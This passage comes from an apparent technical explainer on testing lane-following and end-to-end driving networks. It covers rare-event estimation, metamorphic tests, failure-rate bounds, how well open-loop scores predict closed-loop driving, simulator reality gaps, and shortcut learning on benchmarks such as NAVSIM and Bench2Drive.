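The estimate can be badly wrong if the tester guesses wrongly where the failures are. Suppose the car also leaves its lane on one clear drive in 10,000. The true failure rate is then about two in 10,000, but the 500 clear drives have a 95% chance of including no such failure, so the estimate will usually be half the true value. If one occurs, its weight is 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and it alone raises the estimate by 20 in 10,000. The correction also depends on p, so if thick fog actually occurs on one drive in 200, the true rate is five times the estimate, however many simulations the tester runs.

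Ideally, q would produce only failures, in proportion to how likely they are. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing the failure rate, so algorithms approach it in stages. One such algorithm is adaptive multilevel splitting. For the lane follower, it could work like this:

1. Run 1,000 drives drawn from p and keep the 10% with the smallest margins. Suppose these are all below 0.30 metres.
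2. Copy the kept drives until there are 1,000 again, and change each copy at random, in a way that respects p and keeps the margin below 0.30 metres.
3. Again keep the worst 10%, which might all be below 0.17 metres, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

If this takes four rounds, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Each round estimates only a probability of 10%, which doesn't take many runs.

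*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applied this method to openpilot, the driver-assistance system in the simulated cyclist crash. It scored each run by time to collision and estimated about one failure in 10,000 simulations, or one in 1,250 miles. These figures imply about 200 metres of driving per simulation. Ordinary random sampling would have needed about 100 times as many runs. An earlier framework, from *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), was 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling on a highway scenario.

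The openpilot study also found groups of failures linked to sun and rain, which could be more useful to a developer than the failure rate. The rate holds only for the simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than the simulated ones, one in 1,250 miles is too low. The simulation also left out the radar, which openpilot combines with its camera. Radar might have prevented some failures, though it did not prevent the cyclist crash.

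### Judging an output when the right answer is unknown

These methods assume that the tester can recognise a failure, which is hard with only a photograph and a steering angle.

A metamorphic test compares two outputs instead of checking one against a right answer. In the procedure *MarMot* (2023) describes, the tester changes a source input in a known way to make a follow-up input, then checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. *DeepRoad* (2018) uses the sine function as an example. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program gives exactly the negative of that value for −0.7. For driving, DeepRoad used a neural network to turn fine-weather images into rainy ones, for which a steering network should give roughly the same angle. Fog should also barely change the angle, so a lane follower passes if it returns 2.0 degrees for a clear image and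 2.1 degrees for the same image with added fog. If it returns 5 degrees for the foggy image, the tester can tell that at least one of the two angles is wrong without knowing the correct one.

How much change to allow is a matter of judgement. *DeepTest* (2017) points out that a strict limit flags harmless differences and a loose one misses real errors. It allows changes up to the network's usual error on the original images multiplied by an adjustable factor λ. This makes the test more lenient for a worse network. A network with twice another's usual error may change its angle by twice as much before the test flags it.

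*MarMot* notes that passing a metamorphic test doesn't show that the output is correct. A network that always steers straight ahead would pass every fog test, because adding fog wouldn't change its output.

The test can also flag correct behaviour because the rule itself is wrong. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists rules for a car avoiding an obstacle. Two of them require the steering to stay the same if the car's speed or position changes. For a lane follower, both would be wrong near a bend, because a faster car has to begin turning earlier and a car that has drifted to the left has to steer right. Another rule requires the car to slow down at night, so some outputs should change with the light. That rule can't be used to test a network that outputs only a steering angle.

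*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes a rule that the steering should barely change if the lane becomes narrower. The rule is correct if both edges move inwards equally. But if only the left edge moves inwards, by 50 centimetres, the centre of the lane shifts 25 centimetres to the right, and a good network should follow it.

A follow-up image may also be invalid. An image generator that adds snow may erase a lane line or bend the road, and fog can be so thick that the image no longer shows which way the road turns. *AutoMT* (2025), which derives its rules from written traffic laws and tests PilotNet among other networks, discards any generated case that fails even one of three yes-or-no checks. It then takes the median output over all frames to reduce the effect of outliers. This also hides short errors, since a sharp swerve in three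 frames out of 20 leaves the median almost unchanged.

In tests of a whole car, the two runs may differ in ways the tester did not intend. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) mentions false alarms caused by unexpected changes in the simulated environment. For example, if another vehicle brakes only in the second run, the tested car should also behave differently. The paper argues that the rules are useful even if incomplete or imperfect. This is true for a developer looking for faults, who can inspect a false alarm and dismiss it, but less true for someone who wants to count failures.

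A tester can also run several networks on the same image and look for disagreement. If three lane followers return steering angles of 2 degrees and a fourth returns 9, the fourth is probably wrong. But two networks may give different angles and both be right. They may also make the same mistake, which the comparison would not detect. The correlated errors that Gottschalk and colleagues measured suggest that this can happen.

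A requirement on the car's behaviour avoids most of these problems. The 0.668-metre rule can be checked without knowing the correct steering angle, and isolated errors rarely break it. *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) explains that one wrong steering output rarely moves a car off its path, because the vehicle limits how quickly the steering can change and dozens of new images arrive every second. But the rule is still crude. It passes a car that weaves from side to side within the limit, and it fails one that crosses a line to avoid a pedestrian.

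### What a clean record proves

Suppose a module completes n independent runs without a failure. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This equals 5% when np is 3.0, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≤ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, that many clean runs in a row would occur less than one time in 20. Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which is much weaker for rare failures. With that bound, showing that a module fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 requires 1.8 million clean runs instead of 3,000.

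The same rule works for distance. After d kilometres without a lane departure, the upper bound is 3/d departures per kilometre. The table shows how far the lane follower would have to drive at 20 miles per hour, the speed in the study by Ghalan and colleagues.

| Rate to rule out | Clean distance needed | Driving time |
|---|---|---|
| One departure per 100 km | 300 km | 9 hours |
| One departure per 10,000 km | 30,000 km | 39 days |
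| One departure per million km | 3 million km | 10.6 years |

A single departure along the way increases the distance needed by more than half, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7.

Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that, on a motorway with one fatal crash per 662 million kilometres, an automated car would have to drive about 6.62 billion kilometres to show that it has fewer. The 3/n rule gives only about 2 billion, but it assumes that no fatal crash happens in that distance. Cars at the existing rate would have about ten fatal crashes in 6.62 billion kilometres, so a record of four would be good evidence of an improvement. Neither distance is practical for a test fleet, so *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* uses simulation.

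All these figures assume independent runs. Ghalan and colleagues drove three laps, about 6.9 kilometres, in each condition on the arterial road. Even if the laps were independent, three without a departure would rule out only rates above 0.44 departures per kilometre, or about one per lap. But the team deliberately made the simulator repeatable, so the laps are not independent, and the second and third add very little information.

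Real driving has a similar problem. Suppose a car drives 50 kilometres a day on the same road for 60 days without leaving its lane. The formula gives at most one departure per 1,000 kilometres. But if departures depend mainly on the weather, all the kilometres on one day succeed or fail together. The sample is then 60 days instead of 3,000 kilometres, and it shows only that fewer than about 5% of days would have a departure. If all 60 days were in summer, it provides no evidence about winter.

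The runs must also resemble the driving to which the bound will apply. A search that finds no failure in 1,000 runs does not give a bound of 3/1,000, because the search algorithm chose the scenes. The count also has to start again after retraining. If a tester finds a failure, retrains the network until it passes that scene and then reports no failures, the report omits the most important evidence, which is the original failure.

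A small colour image of the kind PilotNet receives has 39,600 values. If each can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 95,000 digits. In 3,000 kilometres at 20 miles per hour, with five images a second, the network receives about 1.7 million of them. This does not affect the 3/n bound, which concerns how often failures occur in driving like that in the test, not what share of all possible images would cause one. The bound therefore gives no assurance about images that such driving rarely or never produces. Searching over scenes helps only a little, because it varies only the weather, roads and traffic. Von Stein and colleagues consider such methods ineffective at exploring the much larger space of images. They designed patterns for a roadside billboard that steered a simulated car off the road. A car could drive 3,000 kilometres without a failure because it passed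 no such billboard, and then leave the road at the first one it meets.

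## Why small steering errors on recorded images do not show that a car stays in its lane

Letting a network drive thousands of kilometres is slow and expensive, so many testers run it on recorded images and compare its steering with the human driver's. This test is cheap and gives the same result every time. But a network can do well on it and still leave its lane when it drives, because a human steered the recorded car and the network's errors had no effect on where the car went.

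If the network steers too far left on one recorded image, the next image still shows the road from where the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the same error turns the car slightly, so the next image is taken from slightly further left, and any error there adds to the first.

### Two networks with the same average error

Suppose two lane-following networks each steer the car used to calculate the steering tolerance of 0.84 degrees. The road is straight, the speed is 20 miles per hour, and each network issues a command every 0.2 seconds. Both are wrong by exactly 0.84 degrees on every recorded image, but one always errs to the left while the other alternates between left and right. They have the same mean absolute error and the same mean squared error. The table shows how far each car moves from the lane centre if nothing corrects the errors.

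| Time | Always left | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 1 s | 20 cm | 4 cm |
| 1.85 s | 67 cm | 7 cm |

If the car always errs to the left, its side reaches the line after 1.85 seconds. If the errors alternate between left and right, each error to the left turns the car by half a degree and the next one straightens it, so the car drifts sideways at about 4 centimetres per second. At that rate it would take about 17 seconds to reach the line, which leaves the network plenty of time to steer back.

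A tester can tell these two networks apart by keeping the sign of each error, since the signed errors average 0.84 degrees for one and about zero for the other. But a signed average doesn't measure how a network steers once the car is off centre. Suppose two other networks both pull left by 0.84 degrees, but also steer back towards the centre, one by 1 degree for each metre the car is off centre and the other by 2. The first network's correction balances the pull only at 0.84 metres, which is outside the lane. With the second, the car settles at 0.42 metres and stays in its lane, provided the network also corrects its heading well enough not to overshoot. If the human driver stayed within 10 centimetres of the centre, these two networks' commands never differ by more than 0.1 degrees on the recorded images.

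The correction may also fail altogether. Guan and colleagues describe how errors compound once a network leaves the expert's path and enters situations that are rare in its training data. PilotNet's training data included shifted images to prevent this, but a test on ordinary recordings doesn't show whether they worked.

### How well recorded-image scores predict driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how steering error on recorded images relates to driving success. They trained 45 networks in the CARLA simulator, varying the amount of training data from 0.2 to 80 hours, the number of layers from 4 to 12, and the training method. The networks controlled only the steering, and the expert program that had produced the training data controlled the throttle and brake. In each evaluation, a network attempted 25 trips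 through a simulated town with traffic, and its success rate was the share it completed.

The team then correlated success rates in a new town and new weather with six error measures on recorded images from a single front camera. The table gives the strength of each correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Error measure | What it measures | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
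| Squared | Average squared difference from the expert's steering | 0.39 |
| Absolute | Average size of the difference | 0.61 |
| Speed-weighted | Absolute error multiplied by speed | No better than absolute error |
| Cumulative | Signed, speed-weighted errors added up over successive images | No better than absolute error |
| Direction | Share of images where network and expert disagree about left, straight or right | 0.65 |
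| Relative | Share of images where the error exceeds a set fraction of the expert's angle | 0.64 |

These figures cover only the half of the results with the lowest error on each measure, and narrowing the range this way tends to weaken a correlation. Even so, networks with the same squared error can perform very differently on the road. In the new town, two networks both had a squared error of 0.0066, but one completed 14 of its 25 trips and the other completed only 1.

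The cumulative error should distinguish a steady pull to one side from harmless alternation between left and right, yet it predicted success no better than the absolute error. This is probably because all the images came from the expert's own path. When Codevilla and colleagues returned to the squared error and added images from two cameras turned 30 degrees to the left and right, its correlation with success rose from 0.39 to 0.77, a larger gain than any change of formula gave. When they instead used recordings in which they had disturbed the expert's steering, so that it had to recover, the correlation rose to 0.54.

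Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compared pass-or-fail verdicts instead. They tested Autumn and Chauffeur, two steering networks from a public challenge run by the company Udacity, on 50 scenarios in a commercial simulator. The verdicts on recorded images and when driving differed in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In each of these scenarios, the network passed on recorded images and failed when driving.

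A larger study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), later added a third Udacity network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios that covered every pair of values for 32 settings, such as road type and weather. A network passed the image test if its mean steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and passed the driving test if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane centre.

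| Network | Passed both | Passed on images only | Passed when driving only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The verdicts from testing on images and from driving differed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In one scenario, the network's steering error was below one degree on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. The two networks that passed only when driving passed narrowly, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that they would have drifted further on a longer road.

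The pass mark for images was lenient, which probably inflated the disagreement. The team chose 2.5 degrees as the error that moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct if the car's heading is off by a constant 2.5 degrees, but front wheels held 2.5 degrees off keep turning the car, and would move one with a three-metre wheelbase about 3.7 metres sideways in that time. For a one-metre shift, the pass mark would be about 0.7 degrees. The team reports that halving the mark to 1.25 degrees still left many disagreements. The rank correlation between the image error and the distance from the lane centre, which doesn't depend on any pass mark, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

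In 74 of the 76 cases where a network failed on images, it also failed when it drove. This is limited evidence that failure on images predicts failure in driving, because the networks failed 83% of all the driving tests and would probably have failed most of those cases anyway. The networks' developers had trained them on real footage, but the tests used simulated roads, some in snow or rain.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the image test alone would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation. No rule predicted agreement between the image test and the driving test with a probability above 71%, and the best one applied only to Chauffeur on certain straight roads. One rule predicted disagreement much more reliably. On curved roads, Autumn's two test results differed about 95% of the time. A tester who used the image test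 to decide which driving tests to skip would therefore miss many failures.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

For networks that output a path, the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM scores where the path leads instead of its distance from the human's path. It takes one path from the network at a point in a recorded drive and calculates what would happen if the car followed it for four seconds while all other road users moved as they did in the recording. The score is

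NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, EP measures its progress along the route, and C measures comfort. A path with full marks for everything except progress, where it gets 0.8, scores 11/12, or 0.92. A path that leaves the drivable area scores zero. The network never has to respond to the results of its own path, so errors can't build up from one decision to the next.

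Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, covering 44 kinds of situation. Its driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (factor 0.6) and runs a red light (factor 0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes without a violation.

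*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) compared published results from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Across eight driving systems, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90. The older measure, average distance from the human's path, did not correlate significantly with the driving score across seven systems. This suggests that open-loop tests have become much better at ranking systems, although with only eight systems the true correlation for NAVSIM could be as low as about 0.5.

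A good ranking doesn't show that a system drives safely. Of the eight systems, SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM collision score, 99.5%, but completed only 42% of Bench2Drive's routes without a violation. Unlike NAVSIM, Bench2Drive has routes longer than four seconds, traffic that reacts to the car, and simulated images. Wang and colleagues suggest that small deviations grow over a long route. For example, a slightly slow car may miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time.

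SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower Bench2Drive rank to overly cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises. But they also say that the version of the driving score they used here omits the penalty for slow driving and relaxes the time limit, so their explanation is doubtful. Across the eight systems, NAVSIM's progress score predicted the driving score better than its collision score did, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. The collision scores ranged only from 97.8% to 99.5%, which gave little basis for prediction.

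Open-loop results may be more useful when a developer compares similar networks. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo which found that, within one family of networks, open-loop error and closed-loop failure rate follow a predictable curve as training data and computing power grow. The relationship did not hold across different families. A team that only adds training data to the same lane-following network could therefore track its progress on recorded images, once it has measured the relationship in closed-loop tests.

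### When the test steers the car

A closed-loop benchmark can also give misleading results. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes replaces a network's steering with its own. The controller calculates one steering angle towards a point on the network's path, about four metres ahead, and another towards a target point on the planned route. It uses the angle towards the target point if that angle is smaller or if the car is far off its path. In some scenarios, the controller replaced the network's steering in more than half of all frames.

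The replacement corrects the drift that a closed-loop test should reveal. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned the replacement off and reran two well-known end-to-end systems on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it no longer completed any route without a violation. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. With the default controller, a baseline that steered towards the target points without using its sensors scored 48.57. Ten routes are a small sample, but UniAD's 34-point fall is far larger than the run-to-run variation of about five points that Wang and colleagues report for CARLA tests.

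Another problem was how far ahead of the car the target points were. In the training data, they were usually about five metres away, but in the benchmark the median distance was 65 metres for UniAD and 17 metres for VAD. Bringing the target points closer to the training distance raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32. These score gains of six or seven points could partly be due to chance.

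The correlation of 0.90 between the two benchmarks holds after the correction to UniAD, which already had the lowest driving score of the eight systems. The default controller doesn't affect SparseDriveV2, which had the highest score. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not examine the other six.

They also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. The benchmark divides each drive into one-second pieces and counts the comfortable ones. Stationary pieces always passed, but errors in the code, such as mixing up degrees and radians, made almost all moving pieces fail. Across eight systems, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97. Correcting the code and scoring each stretch of road instead of each second reduced it to 0.06. A car that stops in its lane never leaves it, so a lane-following test should likewise count departures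 per kilometre driven and record whether the car finished the route.

### The simulator as a second function

Closed-loop tests on real roads are costly and can be dangerous, so most take place in a simulator. The tester runs f(g(s)), where the simulator g turns a scene s into the image that the network f receives. The simulator also calculates how the car moves in response to each command. An error in the network, the simulated image or the car's simulated motion may therefore cause a lane departure.

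*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, an October 2026 review of 235 studies, describes two kinds of wrong test result. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the car passes in simulation but fails on the road. Faults in the simulator cause false alarms, where a car that would pass on the road fails in simulation.

The review describes a chain in which a difference between simulation and reality may change the system's behaviour, which may in turn change the verdict. Better images may leave the steering as it was, while a small timing difference can decide whether a car brakes soon enough. For lane following, a tester could measure the chain as follows:

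1. Drive a real car along a test track and record its images and exact positions.
2. Render simulated images from the same positions, run the network on both sets, and compare the steering angles, keeping the sign of each difference.
3. Let the network drive the real track and its simulated copy, several times each, and compare the cross-track errors.
4. Repeat this on many roads and count how often the two verdicts differ.

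Ul Haq and colleagues did a version of the second step. They matched 92 simulated drives to similar stretches of real footage, all in sunny weather. Each network's mean error on the simulated and real images differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of pairs for Autumn and 97% for Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur. They concluded that simulated images are a reliable alternative to real ones. That conclusion is too strong for a closed-loop test, because 2.5 degrees is three times the tolerance for a steady error at 20 miles per hour, and they did not compare how the car would drive.

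According to the review, 107 studies compared sensor data or perception, 96 compared driving behaviour, 37 compared vehicle motion and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three compared all four, and even comparing all four doesn't show that a difference in one caused a difference in the next. The review calls for collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report both false passes and false failures.

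An overall agreement rate between simulation and reality can hide the more dangerous kind of disagreement, where the car leaves its lane only in reality. Suppose a lane follower drives 100 stretches of road, both in simulation and in reality. It stays in its lane both times on 80 of them and leaves it both times on 5. On 9 it leaves only in simulation, and on 6 only in reality. The two results agree on 85% of the stretches, but 6 of the 11 real departures did not occur in simulation.

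How much such errors matter depends on the conclusion the tester wants to draw. The review distinguishes between finding failures, comparing versions of a system, passing or failing it, and estimating its risk on the road. The errors matter least when the tester is looking for failures. If the car leaves its lane on a simulated bend, engineers can try a similar bend on a test track, and a false alarm only wastes their time. But finding no failure in simulation doesn't rule out failures that the simulator can't reproduce.

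A comparison between two networks in a simulator carries over to real roads if the simulator affects both alike, but results from Ul Haq and colleagues show that it may not. In every pair of real and simulated images where Chauffeur's errors differed by more than 2.5 degrees, the error was larger on the simulated image. Autumn and Komanda rarely showed such a difference. A comparison in that simulator could therefore make Chauffeur seem worse than it would be on a real road.

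In the simulated laps by Ghalan and colleagues, the car passed in low sun with almost no margin, so a slightly different camera image or tyre model could reverse the verdict. The clear-weather verdict had a wider margin and could hold despite a larger difference.

Estimating a failure rate is the most demanding use of a simulator, because the simulator has to produce failures as often as real driving does. If it reproduces only half of the real failures and adds no false ones, the estimate from a million simulated drives will be very precise but only about half the true rate.

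## Correct outputs produced for the wrong reasons

A lane-following network can stay in its lane throughout a closed-loop test by relying on a cue that the test roads happen to share but other roads lack.

Suppose engineers train two lane followers in a town where a kerb runs half a metre outside the right-hand lane line on every street. Network A steers by the painted line and network B by the kerb. Because the spacing between line and kerb never changes, both networks return the same steering angle on every test image, and both keep the car in its lane when they drive. They therefore get the same score on any metric calculated from these outputs. At a bus bay, where the kerb moves out by three metres and the line continues straight, network A stays in the lane and network B steers into the bay.

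For network B the kerb is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right output in the data but is not the reason the output is right. It can still be a useful cue on some roads. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced PilotNet. On streets without painted lanes, these included parked cars and the grass at the road's edge, which a human driver would use too. Such a cue causes trouble only where it doesn't follow the lane.

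In 1991, Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, was riding in a Humvee steered by one of his networks when it swerved as it approached a bridge. He grabbed the wheel in time. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he found the cause only after testing the network's responses to many different images. The network had been using grassy roadsides to find the direction of the road, and this failed at the bridge. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes ALVINN as developing filters for image features that correlate with the correct steering direction. On single-lane roads without markings, these were usually road-shaped regions, and on highways they were the painted lane markers. Training rewards any feature that correlates with the right answer, even if a driver would not accept it as a reason to steer that way.

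*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) calls this situation underspecification and deliberately produces it by training several models that perform alike on familiar data but differently on other data. It concludes that familiar data can't reliably show which model will do best elsewhere, and that a model may do well on unfamiliar data by accident. Network B, for example, would pass in a second town with equally regular kerbs.

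### Causal confusion

Networks that learn by imitation are prone to shortcuts because a driver's actions leave traces in the recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn from the same drives. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking, while the second has to learn from the road, for instance from a pedestrian ahead.

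This error barely lowers accuracy on recorded drives. Suppose the driver brakes for five seconds in every 50, and the camera records ten frames a second. A network that brakes whenever the brake indicator light is on is wrong on the first frame of braking, before the light appears, and on the first frame afterwards, while the light is still on. That is two errors in 500 frames, or 99.6% accuracy. When the same network drives, the light never comes on because nothing applies the brake, so the car never brakes.

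Causal confusion can make a network drive worse when it is given more information. De Haan and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert playing the video game Pong and, for some of them, printed the player's previous action on the screen. Those networks predicted the expert's moves better on recordings they had not trained on but scored worse when they played. In an earlier driving experiment that the paper cites, a network given the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one without them, but it needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3 and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs. A lane follower that receives its own past steering angles could go wrong in the same way, because repeating the last angle is nearly always accurate on a smooth drive.

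Researchers disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work attributed the problem not to causal confusion but to the network's own actions, which take it into situations unlike its training data. The 2026 paper considers the problem unsolved under either explanation. One form is the inertia problem, in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Another is the copycat problem, in which a network repeats its previous action. Each form has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general remedy, asking an expert for the right action in the situations the network gets itself into, is expensive.

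Shortcuts can also come from the scene. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *CausalVAD* that if other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, a network may learn to treat intersections as a cue to slow down. It might then slow at empty intersections and react late to a car that brakes elsewhere.

### Planning without a camera on nuScenes

In 2023, two groups showed that planners without cameras could score well on a widely used test of end-to-end driving. The test used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and measured the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a small network the car's past path, speed and similar data, without camera images. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners with cameras.

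In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path because it came from a human driver. Their small network received only the route command and the car's speed, acceleration and heading. The table compares this network with UniAD and VAD, averaging the results for one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Planner | Average error | Plans that hit the road edge |
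|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras and car's state | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD, cameras and car's state | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| VAD, blank images and car's state | 0.46 m | 3.7% |
| Small network, car's state and route command | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.6% |

The small network did well because 73.9% of the data is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right. When given blank images, VAD detected nothing, yet its plans moved only slightly further from the human driver's. Halving the speed input raised the error to 3.19 metres. Li and colleagues consider this sensitivity dangerous, but it is weaker evidence than the blank-image result, because any planner that receives half the true speed should plan a shorter path. The road-edge measure they introduced shows that the images did contribute something.

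Later benchmarks made this shortcut less useful. NAVSIM, which scores a four-second path by where it leads, excludes scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed. A small network given only the car's state scores 66.4 out of 100 there, far below the best systems with cameras. In November 2026, *GWMDriveVLA* retrained a driving model without the car's state, which lowered its NAVSIM score by only 0.6 points. The cameras can therefore supply nearly everything the score requires. This doesn't show which input the original model relied on, because the retrained model is a different network.

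### Driving from memory

In August 2026 a team at Bosch tested whether the newer benchmarks require a planner to react to current traffic. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, took DrivoR, an end-to-end planner with a high NAVSIM score, and replaced its current camera images with memories of earlier drives at the same place. Their method works as follows:

1. DrivoR's image encoder turns the camera images from each moment of the training drives into 64 lists of numbers, called tokens. The team stored these with the car's position and heading.
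2. During a test, the system receives no current images. It looks up as many as ten memories recorded within 20 metres of the car, using at most one from each earlier drive.
3. A small trained network compresses each memory to eight tokens, taking into account where the earlier car was relative to the present one.
4. DrivoR's planner, which the team briefly retrained for this purpose, receives the memories together with the car's current speed, acceleration and route command. It proposes several paths and chooses the one it scores highest.

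Most of the NAVSIM memories came from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They can contain the road layout and hints about how busy the place usually is, but not the pedestrian crossing now or the current colour of a traffic light. In the table of results, higher scores are better. RealEngine and HUGSIM are simulators built from real recordings.

| Test | Cameras | Memory | Neither |
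|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, safety tests with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

On NAVSIM v1, memory recovered 18.2 of the 20.8 points that cameras add, or 88%. On the closed-loop Bench2Drive, it recovered 47% of the difference in driving score. In RealEngine's safety tests, the planner did worse with memory than with neither memory nor cameras, though there were only 21 tests.

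Löwens and colleagues explain the NAVSIM result mainly by the car's recorded speed and acceleration. If the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner can tell from these values. A memory of the crosswalk ahead then gives it enough context to keep braking until the test ends four seconds later. The planner also drove more cautiously where traffic was likely, which avoided collisions but reduced its progress somewhat. On Bench2Drive, every route starts with the car standing still, so the planner cannot infer what comes next from the car's initial state. The routes are also long enough for the car to meet more traffic that it cannot detect.

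Even with no information about the traffic, the planner completed 21 of 220 routes without a violation, including all five in which another vehicle merges from a slip road onto a highway. Those five routes test whether the planner reacts to traffic, but it passed them because it had learned to slow down before the merge whether or not a vehicle was there.

The study is evidence about the benchmarks. It doesn't show that DrivoR ignores traffic when it has cameras, because the planner that used memories was trained further to use them. The Bench2Drive scores come from the team's own version of DrivoR, which scores well below the best published systems. A stronger planner with cameras would probably outperform the planner that used memories by a wider margin.

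Networks might also score well by memorising the test locations, since the training and test drives overlap. To check this, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, then tested the camera version of DrivoR there. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause. It also makes sense to test a lane follower away from its training roads, where it might have learned that a certain barn comes just before a left bend. But testing in a new town would not reveal the problem with network B if that town had the same kerbs.

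### Removing the pedestrian from the image

To find out what a particular network uses, a tester can edit one thing in its input, as in a metamorphic test. Yang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (September 2026) with six released driving policies, networks that turn sensor data into a planned path. They made two edited versions of each recorded frame. In one, they erased a pedestrian and filled the gap with generated background. In the other, they kept the pedestrian but darkened and tinted the image to look like night.

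Each policy therefore produced three plans: O for the original frame, R with the pedestrian removed and N with the night-style lighting. Two distances summarise the differences:

F = average distance between O and R over 2.5 seconds

I = average distance between O and N over 2.5 seconds

Suppose a car plans to cover 10 metres with the pedestrian in the image and 12 metres without, at constant speed in both cases. The gap between the plans grows steadily from zero to two metres, so F is one metre. If darkening the image shortens the plan by four metres, I is two metres. Darkening, which should make little difference to the path, then moves the plan twice as far as the pedestrian does.

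F measures how far the plan moves, but not whether it moves towards or away from the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues therefore counted a response as avoidance only if F was at least half a metre and the plan's average clearance from the pedestrian also increased by at least half a metre. Where they had a night-style plan to compare, they also required F to be larger than I.

They applied this to 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. The recorded car was stationary in most of them, so they also ran each scene with the speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 of the resulting 4,428 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Of these, 15 (1.9%) showed real avoidance when the pedestrian was in the image. The team did not apply the comparison with I at the added speeds, and doing so could only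 have lowered the count.

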